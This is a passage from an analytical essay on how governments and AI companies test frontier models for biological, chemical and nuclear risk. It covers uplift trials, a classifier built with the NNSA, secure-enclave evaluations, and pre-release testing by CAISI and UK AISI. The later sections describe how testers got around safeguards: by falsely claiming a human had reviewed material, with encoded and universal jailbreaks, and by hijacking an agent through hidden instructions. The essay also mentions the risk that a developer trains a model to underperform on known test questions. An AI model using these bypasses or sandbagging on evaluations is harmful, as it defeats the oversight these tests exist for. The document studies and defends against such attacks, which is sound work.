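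Larger effects are less consistent with the data. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome extends to 2.62 times the internet group's rate, or about 17% of novices. If the models let most novices do this work, the results would have shown it clearly. That doesn't quite settle the matter for weapons, because a rise from 7% to 17% would matter if many people were trying.

The set-up could also mislead in both directions. The tasks were easier than a real attempt because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and ready supplies, and did each task separately instead of as part of one project. But they had only eight weeks, worked alone, and often made little use of the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The trial also did not measure how much the models help trained biologists, who might gain more because they can spot a wrong answer.

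Most important, the trial tested models from mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks, and by December 2026 all of these models were several releases old. Hong and colleagues caution against using their figures as a worst case. Before citing the trial as reassurance about a new model, a company would have to show that the model gives no better advice than the old ones did, which, judging by the benchmarks, it probably couldn't do.

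### Is practical skill the real obstacle?

Many biologists think that written tests overstate the danger because knowing what to do is easier than doing it. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that this skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory that reading cannot supply. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less at the bench. In Active Site's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, as one would expect if people needed to watch someone do the work.

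Some results from the same trial fit poorly with this view. Growing cells was supposed to rely most on tacit skill, such as keeping samples sterile and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. Most of them failed the DNA task, where much of the difficulty is in planning rather than hands-on work.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Before doing any physical assembly, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which is purely a reasoning problem. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 went into their last attempt with the right pieces and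 the right method. Twelve people produced the correct result, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29, so fewer of the failures seem to come from the physical work than the original count suggested.

The models had often given wrong advice. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That forecast is reasonable, but although these novices needed better advice, nobody has yet shown that it would have been enough. The 41% may also overstate what the novices could do, since those who chose the right pieces may have been more able than the rest.

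The other half of the objection concerns materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) gives the usual reply, that much biological work, unlike nuclear work, needs only common equipment and supplies. This is true within limits, but Active Site's trial can't test it because the organisers had bought everything. Materials may well remain a serious obstacle, especially where suppliers screen their customers. I think the practical-skill objection supports a narrower conclusion than its supporters draw. It is a good reason to distrust exam scores as a measure of danger, but it does little to show that the uplift measured in 2025 will stay small.

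### DualChem: a chemistry test made with the government

Chemistry has had less public testing than biology. Scale AI's chemistry test, DualChem, came out of a research agreement the company signed with the US institute in February 2025. That agreement is separate from the institute's agreements with AI developers to test their models.

Most safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses plainly harmful requests. Scale wanted to study requests that a graduate student and a poisoner might word identically. Sehwag (2026) reports in *Introducing DualChem* that chemists wrote 600 such questions, on subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and that reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. Scale then tested more than 30 models, measuring whether their answers were correct, whether they recognised that a question had a harmful use, and whether they answered anyway.

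The models averaged about 50% and the best reached about 67%. Scale also gave questions to people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one. This 16-point gain is substantial, but the assisted score is no better than the average model's score alone, so the participants may have contributed little beyond passing on the model's answers.

The implications for weapons are less clear. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests reading safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Scale measured written answers from people who already had chemistry degrees. Its results support the claim that models help such people with difficult chemistry questions, but they don't show that a novice could make anything.

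Measured uplift also depends on what the model's help is compared with. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, focuses on how much risk a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. FedScoop describes DualChem's uplift as help beyond a person's existing knowledge, which is easier for a model to improve on than knowledge plus a search engine. Scale's announcement gives the two scores but not the number of participants or a margin of error.

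The findings on refusals seem more useful to a government. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and then answered it in full. That may be correct behaviour, since the questions were ambiguous by design and a model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. One would still expect more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers found no such relationship. The models' ratings of how dangerous a question was also agreed only weakly with the experts' ratings. A safeguard that relies on the model to assess chemistry questions is therefore likely to be unreliable, regardless of the uplift figure.

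Scale published the subject areas, general design and overall results but withheld the question data. An outside chemist therefore has to rely on Scale and the institute to judge whether the questions are good proxies for anything dangerous.

### A shared threshold with an undefined word in it

Even after a perfect trial, a company would still have to decide how much uplift is too much. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) tried to establish what its members already agreed on. All six had some version of a threshold based on whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with the other resources they have. They did not have the same agreement about help to experts.

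The Forum admits that nobody has defined "significantly", and it found no settled baseline. It advises companies to combine several kinds of test because a single result will rarely be conclusive, but it is still unclear which combination would be enough.

Although the companies had agreed on wording, an experiment like Active Site's could put the same model above one company's threshold and below another's. As of May 2025, Amazon's threshold required that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon with the model's help. The 5% completion rate in Active Site's harmless exercise falls far short of that. OpenAI's "High" level required only "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task might qualify. Anthropic's threshold assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year, so an eight-week trial would not show whether a model had crossed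 it.

The Forum says that crossing the threshold should lead to further assessment or stronger safeguards. These consequences are modest, partly because the Forum accepts that an attacker who has the information may still lack the necessary laboratories and materials. The threshold's vagueness is therefore more tolerable than it would be in a law, where a company could be penalized for crossing it.

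### Who should see the results

Published test results can help attackers, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) proposes a way to sort the contents of evaluation reports.

| Tier | Who sees it | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research question, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, main findings, limitations |
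| Trusted networks | Relevant agencies, selected researchers, other developers, key vendors | Full attack scenario, detailed methods and analysis, how testers strengthened the model |
| Private | Developer, evaluator and, where appropriate, national security agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, training data, private question sets |

Suppose a company runs a trial like Active Site's on an unreleased model. Of 100 novices with only the internet, 8 complete a harmless exercise, compared with 24 of 100 who also have the model. During the trial, the testers discover a phrasing that gets past the safeguards the company plans to use.

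The company could tell the public that it ran a controlled virology trial in which completion rose from 8% to 24%, along with who took part and how far the result can be trusted. It would tell its trusted contacts which attack scenario the exercise represents and which steps the model helped with most, and give them some detail on the tools or extra training that brought out the model's full ability. It would share the form of words only with people who need it to reduce the risk. It could share more widely once it has fixed the weakness, or after a set period (the Forum suggests 12 months as an example).

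The sorting can change with the result. Because the model in this example has probably crossed a threshold, the company might publish only an overall risk level and move the 24% figure into the trusted tier. If 9 novices had finished instead of 24, some experts the Forum consulted would want more openness than usual, because the company would be claiming that its model lacks a dangerous ability and outsiders would need the details to check that claim.

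There is a good reason to treat the two results differently, but doing so means the public learns least about the models that matter most. The company also decides which results go in the trusted tier, so an agency with access to that tier sees only what the company chose to include and has no independent way of knowing what it left out.

The guidelines are unsettled on other points. The Forum favours naming a model already on the market so that outside experts can help, but also advises against publishing the name of a model with an exploitable weakness. It would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies private or within trusted networks, but Hong and colleagues published theirs at length. An advisory board that included a representative of the Forum, one of the trial's funders, had approved the publication.

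Government agencies appear as recipients throughout the tiers. The Forum offers no equivalent scheme for what an agency might tell a company, such as which steps in an attack scenario are realistic and which ones no competent weapons programme would use.

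## The nuclear classifier: working together when both sides hold secrets

A company cannot lawfully learn much of what it would need to know to judge its own model's nuclear risks. From 2024, Anthropic worked on this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The NNSA turned some of its knowledge into a list it could share, and Anthropic used the list to build a classifier to detect when people seek help with nuclear weapons.

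The work began in April 2024, six months before the White House memorandum on AI and national security. Anthropic placed Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its main models at the time, in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA specialists tried to get dangerous information out of it. They could not have typed classified questions into the public version of Claude. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in such an environment before.

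The 2024 memorandum then directed NNSA to seek to develop, within 120 days, a permanent capability for rapid testing, both classified and unclassified. The testing was to include automated evaluations as well as tests by people.

After about a year of testing, the two sides moved from looking for risks to building a safeguard. Anthropic describes the process in its account of the project:

1. NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.
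2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
3. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of similar ones, some harmful and some harmless.
4. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.
5. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a percentage of real Claude conversations.

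The third step solved the problem that Anthropic found hardest. Testing a classifier requires conversations with known labels, but Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' chats, and NNSA could not give Anthropic its classified material. The test therefore used synthetic prompts, which were not classified and which nobody had ever sent to Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of them.

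A drawback of this solution is that NNSA supplied the indicators and examples and also judged the labels. The test therefore measured how well Anthropic had translated NNSA's list into a program, but not how well the list describes people who actually want a weapon. If the most telling signs were too secret to share, both the classifier and the test would lack them, and the score would be just as high. The repeated cycles may also have inflated the final figures, unless those figures come from prompts that Anthropic had not used in earlier rounds.

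### What the test figures mean

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, which covered the announcement on 21 August 2025, first reported the 5.2% error the wrong way round and later corrected it.

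The text of Anthropic's account gives percentages rather than counts, but the share of harmful prompts in the test can be calculated from them. The classifier's only mistakes were harmful prompts it missed. These were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, so harmful prompts must have made up about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts and 81 harmless ones.

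The prompt counts must be whole numbers, which narrows the possibilities a little. The smallest set of more than 300 prompts that fits the rounded percentages has 12 misses among about 230 harmful prompts, plus between 79 and 91 harmless ones. With a sample of that size, the classifier's true miss rate on harmful prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

The false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, is the weaker of the two results. The classifier flagged none of the 80 harmless prompts in the test, which Anthropic took as a sign that it would not flag legitimate discussions. But by the usual statistical standard, a test of this size cannot exclude a false-positive rate of up to about 4%. If the true rate were 3.7%, the test would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time (0.963⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05).

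A false-positive rate of 4%, or even 1%, is large in practice because almost everyone who talks to Claude is harmless. Suppose that one in every 10,000 conversations is harmful and the false-positive rate is 1%. In a million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches about 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 106 points to a harmful conversation.

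| Assumed false-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged per million | Share of flags that are real | Harmless test prompts needed, all labelled correctly, to exclude a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 39,996 | 1 in 423 | About 75 |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 106 | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 2 | About 30,000 |

The last column shows what a convincing test would have required. Anthropic and NNSA used mostly harmful prompts, which makes sense for measuring how many the classifier misses. To measure false alarms, they would have needed thousands more harmless prompts. These are easier to write because no one needs a security clearance to write, for example, a question about reactor coursework.

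The 96.2% figure is also a poor guide to real use because it depends on the mix of prompts. In the example above, a program that labelled every conversation harmless would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every harmful one.

The share of traffic that the classifier flags is almost equal to its real false-positive rate (1.01% against 1% in the example), because nearly all flags are false when harmful conversations are this rare. Anthropic could publish the flagged share without revealing any nuclear secrets or anyone's conversations.

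### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic wrote that the classifier worked well on real conversations, but that these were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news.

An error like this is worse than it looks in the table, because false flags can come in bursts. One news story can lead many people to ask Claude similar questions on the same day, and a classifier that wrongly flags one of those questions may well flag many of them.

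Anthropic handled these flags with a second stage, which it calls hierarchical summarization. Another system reviews a number of flagged conversations together, and with the extra context it identified the news discussions as harmless. A second stage can make a classifier with many false alarms usable. If it dismissed 99 in every 100 false flags in the 1% example and kept all the real ones, 100 false flags and 95 real ones would remain, few enough for people to read. The account gives no figure for the accuracy of Anthropic's second stage, which matters at least as much as the accuracy of the classifier.

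The account gives one example of a correct detection. Anthropic's own testers, who did not know that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. This is a fair blind test, although such prompts are probably easier to spot than those of a weapons engineer trying to avoid detection.

### Does Claude have anything to give away?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and objects to the whole idea. She called Anthropic's promise that Claude would not help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater" (Gault, 2025, *Anthropic Has a Plan*, WIRED). According to the AI Now Institute's summary, she argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

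Anthropic argued in its announcement of the classifier that as models become more capable, someone has to keep monitoring whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. It also pointed out that reactors and weapons rely on the same physics, so a model can learn a good deal of relevant material without seeing any secret documents.

I think Khlaaf is right that a classifier that catches questions is no evidence that the answers would have been dangerous. NNSA tested for a year to find out whether they would be, but Anthropic's account leaves out what NNSA found, so the public has to take the need for the safeguard on trust. But I think Khlaaf is wrong to conclude that the classifier is useless if Claude has nothing to reveal. The classifier is meant to identify people who want a weapon, and a company or an investigator would like to know about such a person even if Claude's answers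 were worthless.

I think a stronger objection is that the main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is getting the material, and advice from a chatbot does nothing to remove that obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum identified the same bottleneck in its own nuclear work, which took a different direction from Anthropic's.

### Did anyone else adopt it?

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Forum as a blueprint for any AI developer, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. By December 2026, no other developer appears to have announced doing so.

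During 2025 the Frontier Model Forum held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, which the Forum published in January 2026, reports the findings. Experts at the workshops warned that weapons are hard to study without highly classified information. The Forum chose to focus on civilian nuclear sites rather than weapon design. The worst outcomes at these sites are theft of material that could be used in a bomb and sabotage that releases radiation. For plutonium, the most strictly protected category starts at 2 kilograms.

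The experts said AI might help an attacker by combining scattered public information to find weak points in a facility, helping plan the attack, or producing convincing false messages to deceive the staff. The civilian nuclear industry has long been open with the public, which was safer when people had to request documents and read them by hand. The risk from combining public information weakens Khlaaf's premise, at least for attacks on facilities, because a model with no secrets in its training data could still work out something that operators would have preferred to keep secret.

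This choice of subject let the Forum make some progress without security clearances. But plant vulnerabilities and security procedures are often sensitive or classified too, and the Forum concedes that companies will struggle to design tests or set meaningful thresholds without this information. It is also unsure who should act. AI companies could filter their training data or run classifiers that flag keywords, or the nuclear industry could publish less. The update does not discuss the NNSA classifier, and the possible next steps it lists include designing tests that need no classified information.

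The Forum's silence is only weak evidence that nobody adopted the method. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page warns that publishing on AI and nuclear threats can spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. A company that had installed such a classifier might also prefer not to say so.

OpenAI has had access to the same pool of experts. In January 2025 it announced a partnership with the national laboratories and expected the work to lead to wider safety collaboration on CBRN risks, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI announces US National Laboratories partnership*. That August, NNSA (2025) announced that its Los Alamos laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on a classified supercomputer. The announcement concerned using the models for national security research, not filtering what the public asks.

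Copying the approach may also be harder than "easily" suggests. A second company can follow the procedure from Anthropic's description, but it cannot write the indicators itself. It would need NNSA to share the list and probably to check another few hundred labels. Until other developers have a similar classifier, someone Anthropic catches can take the same questions to a competitor.

The partnership then ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to nuclear secrets. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026,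 *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

The review's effect on the classifier is unclear. Anthropic could keep running its existing version, but the indicators would slowly go out of date without NNSA's help. Some classified cooperation with the government did continue. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) described classified testing in June.

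### Running a secret test on a secret model

Synthetic prompts work when the agency can write examples that are safe to share, but not when the test questions themselves must stay secret. Normally, either the agency must then show the company its questions, or the company must give the agency a copy of the model's weights.

Sharing test questions is risky even with an honest company, because they can slip into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out a worse risk, that a dishonest developer who knew the questions could train its model to do badly on exactly those. This would be tempting when a high score brings restrictions.

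Both sides can keep their secrets by using a secure enclave, a protected area inside a computer's processors. The machine's owner can switch it off but should not be able to look inside. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. Each sends a balance to an enclave, which compares the two, reports who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. In an AI evaluation, one side sends the enclave a model and the other sends it a test.

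Before sending anything, each side should use a process called attestation to check what the enclave will do with it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of its software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip signs these hashes, and each side compares them with the ones it expects.

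A suspicious party can compute the expected hashes itself by building the same software from its public source code. Each side also sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the signed report must include, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

The signed report contains a key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses that key to open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave, then the company sends the weights and the evaluator sends the questions. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with another key, which it makes at start-up and destroys at shutdown. A technician at the data centre who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

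Encryption does not limit what the program inside the enclave can do, however. Without other controls, an evaluator could use it to export the weights. Both sides therefore have to approve the code before it runs and agree on which outputs leave the enclave and who receives them. Sharing code for approval is awkward if it contains trade secrets. PySyft, the software that the non-profit OpenMined develops for this purpose, lets each side black out parts of its code. A checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as addition, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

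If NNSA had 500 classified questions, for example, the enclave could put them to a model, mark the answers automatically and release only the number correct. The company would not see the questions, and NNSA would not hold the model's weights. Either the enclave or cleared staff would have to mark the answers.

### The trials so far

OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic ran the first trial in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes it as a test of whether two organisations could agree on and run such a computation at all. The partners used only public material, replacing Anthropic's model with GPT-2, an old public model, and UK AISI's questions with five rows of a public biology dataset. They ran the trial in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud with an NVIDIA H100 chip.

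The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the code. The encryption slows the chip by less than 5%, so the added computing time is not a serious objection to the method.

Trials with real secrets followed in 2026. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let two outside evaluators test its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had ever processed. These covered CBRN weapons and explosives, cyberattacks, self-harm and other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute used its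 own private prompts on harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined reports that neither evaluator could see the model's weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. In the first trial, AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and judged them by hand.

The protection was weaker than the general scheme is meant to provide. Gemini depends on some of Google's proprietary code, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect everything that ran. Outsiders also could not rebuild every part of the system to check the hashes, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

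The last point matters most to a government. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer do not collude against the user. In these trials the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. This arrangement protects well against an evaluator's questions accidentally ending up in training data, but much less against the model's owner deliberately looking at them. An agency worried about deliberate access would do better to use another company's cloud or its own machines. The 2024 pilot was set up to allow either.

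Model size is another limit. The Gemini trial with AVERI used a single H100 chip, while the largest models have more than a trillion parameters and need many chips. Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of messages between chips might leak information about a model, and researchers would have to solve this before a company trusted its best model to a large cluster of enclaves.

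This method doesn't meet all of an agency's needs. Attestation shows which software ran, but the evaluator still needs some assurance that the weights the company sent are the ones its customers use. UK AISI's experience with two versions of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much this can matter. Enclaves also suit a fixed test better than work like NNSA's with Claude, where specialists presumably chose each question based on the last answer. None of these trials involved classified questions, so an agency would first have to decide whether its secrecy rules allow classified material to run on this kind of hardware.

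The US government has started to look into this approach. CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, and NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists national security among the reasons models, data or benchmarks might have to stay confidential. Judging by the trials, the partners will spend most of their effort on helping people understand the system and agree on how to use it. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, an account by a designer who worked on OpenMined's software, found that projects struggled even when the encryption worked, because the organisations had trouble interpreting its guarantees and agreeing on rules. Participants in the 2024 pilot asked for something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows users that a connection is secure without making them read the certificates. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still named legal agreements and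 code review as the main bottleneck.

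## Government testing before release: the CAISI agreements and the UK institute

In most government testing, a company signs an agreement, gives government staff access to a model before release, and trusts them with what they find. This testing does not use secure enclaves.

The US AI Safety Institute announced the first two such agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release, and would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements are memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

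After the institute became CAISI, it renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the older partnerships as "ongoing".

### What the agreements provide

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid users to attack their models, and a tester who tried to jailbreak one could lose their account. The agreements waive those terms, according to a presentation by NIST (2026). They also let the two sides share results confidentially.

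Developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers need these versions to measure capability and can also use them to test safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that government testers could first develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. NIST does not say how often companies decline to supply such versions.

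CAISI gets expertise from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The founding members included ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Institutes of Health. Specialists from these agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and comment on the results. CAISI's agreements with AI developers also support testing in classified environments, like the one where NNSA tested Claude. To get test questions, CAISI has separate research agreements with outside groups such as METR, RAND and SecureBio, and some of these agreements give it access to private benchmarks.

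According to NIST's presentation, one of the taskforce's goals is to pass findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". A company might reasonably want to know what that covers, because the NSA is a member and a report on a model's hacking ability would be as useful to it for spying as for defense.

The agreements are voluntary. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models in June 2026, although OpenAI, Google and others already did so. NIST's announcements mention no power to delay or block a release, and no duty on either side to publish the testers' findings.

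### One test from access to publication

In autumn 2024, for example, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic let them access for a limited period before release. They ran separate tests on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, and compared the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. They gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October. NIST published the public summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, four weeks later.

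| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

Some of these differences are tiny. On the American hacking test, the new model solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes warned that small gaps might fall within the margin of error, and called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. The comparison models change over time, and relative to the ones used here, the new model apparently added little hacking ability.

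On multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks, the model did about as well as the comparison models and usually far worse than human experts. When the American testers gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'. The British institute withheld its biology findings.

Both institutes got past the safeguards they tested. The American testers succeeded in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and UK AISI found that people could get around the safeguards "routinely". Anthropic still released the model. That was defensible given the model's scores, and the institutes cautioned that weak safeguards do not determine a model's risk. But the announced terms would have left the decision to Anthropic even for a much more dangerous model.

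The institutes ran a second joint test, on OpenAI's o1, that December. Their technical report, published by NIST (2024), covers biology, hacking and software development but not safeguards.

### Flaws that testers found and companies fixed

Testing has led to repairs. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. Early access helped CAISI staff understand how the product was built, and in July 2025 they tested the released version by attacking it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, these flaws could have let an attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

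CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

The testers needed further analysis to see that the flaws were serious, and they did this work on a product already in use. If their access had ended at release, they might have dismissed the flaws as harmless or not found them at all.

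UK AISI had a longer collaboration with OpenAI on safeguards against biological misuse, from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided prototypes of its safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about weekly, and OpenAI changed its safeguards as UK AISI found ways through them.

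UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI expects it would have noticed and banned an ordinary attacker who tried the same thing.

Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to its classifiers, including the live scores the classifiers assigned to each conversation. Testers bypassed an early version by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material. Another attack encoded harmful exchanges so effectively that Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of patching the single flaw.

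OpenAI and Anthropic published these accounts on the same day and chose what to include, so failures and disagreements are probably missing. Still, the repairs are specific, which suggests the companies got more from the arrangement than good publicity.

### What the public gets to see

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for a small office. But NIST does not break the total down by company, say how many tests came before release, or report how often a finding led a company to change a model.

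The centre has been more open about Chinese models. It reported that DeepSeek's model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. A second publication found that DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI has also built a program that tries many attacks on AI agents and keeps improving the ones that work. NIST's presentation shows that Chinese models are more vulnerable to these attacks than American ones.

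One innocent reason for this imbalance is that anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them and has no confidentiality to protect. In its AI Action Plan, the administration also told CAISI to study Chinese models for political bias and publish the results where appropriate. However, CAISI's job also includes promoting the adoption of American AI, so it has an interest in how these comparisons turn out. Results that outsiders can reproduce therefore deserve more weight.

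The centre then stopped even this limited publication of reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In July, NIST had launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, according to Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). Such grades would not replace reports on what an attacker can do with a particular model.

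### The American and British institutes compared

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model, but UK AISI has been steadier and far better funded.

| | CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026) | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Publication | Stopped releasing safety reports by August 2026 | Still publishing, including findings that embarrass companies |
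| Special advantage | Classified testing with American weapons and intelligence agencies | Larger resources and long-running work on safeguards |

The American centre also has no statutory basis. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, an administration can rename the centre or change its mission, as the current administration has.

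CAISI's leadership has been unstable. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months in the job, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

In October the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its control, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. This and other reports from that month use the centre's new name, CAISSI.

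Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen. A finding that goes straight to the White House may get a faster response, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened it.

UK AISI has been more willing to report unfavorable results about the companies that give it access. In August 2026 it published findings on harmful actions by Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents during its tests, as The News reported. This is some evidence that an institute can rely on voluntary access and still publish such results, although a company could respond by offering less access next time.

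### The dispute over who tests first

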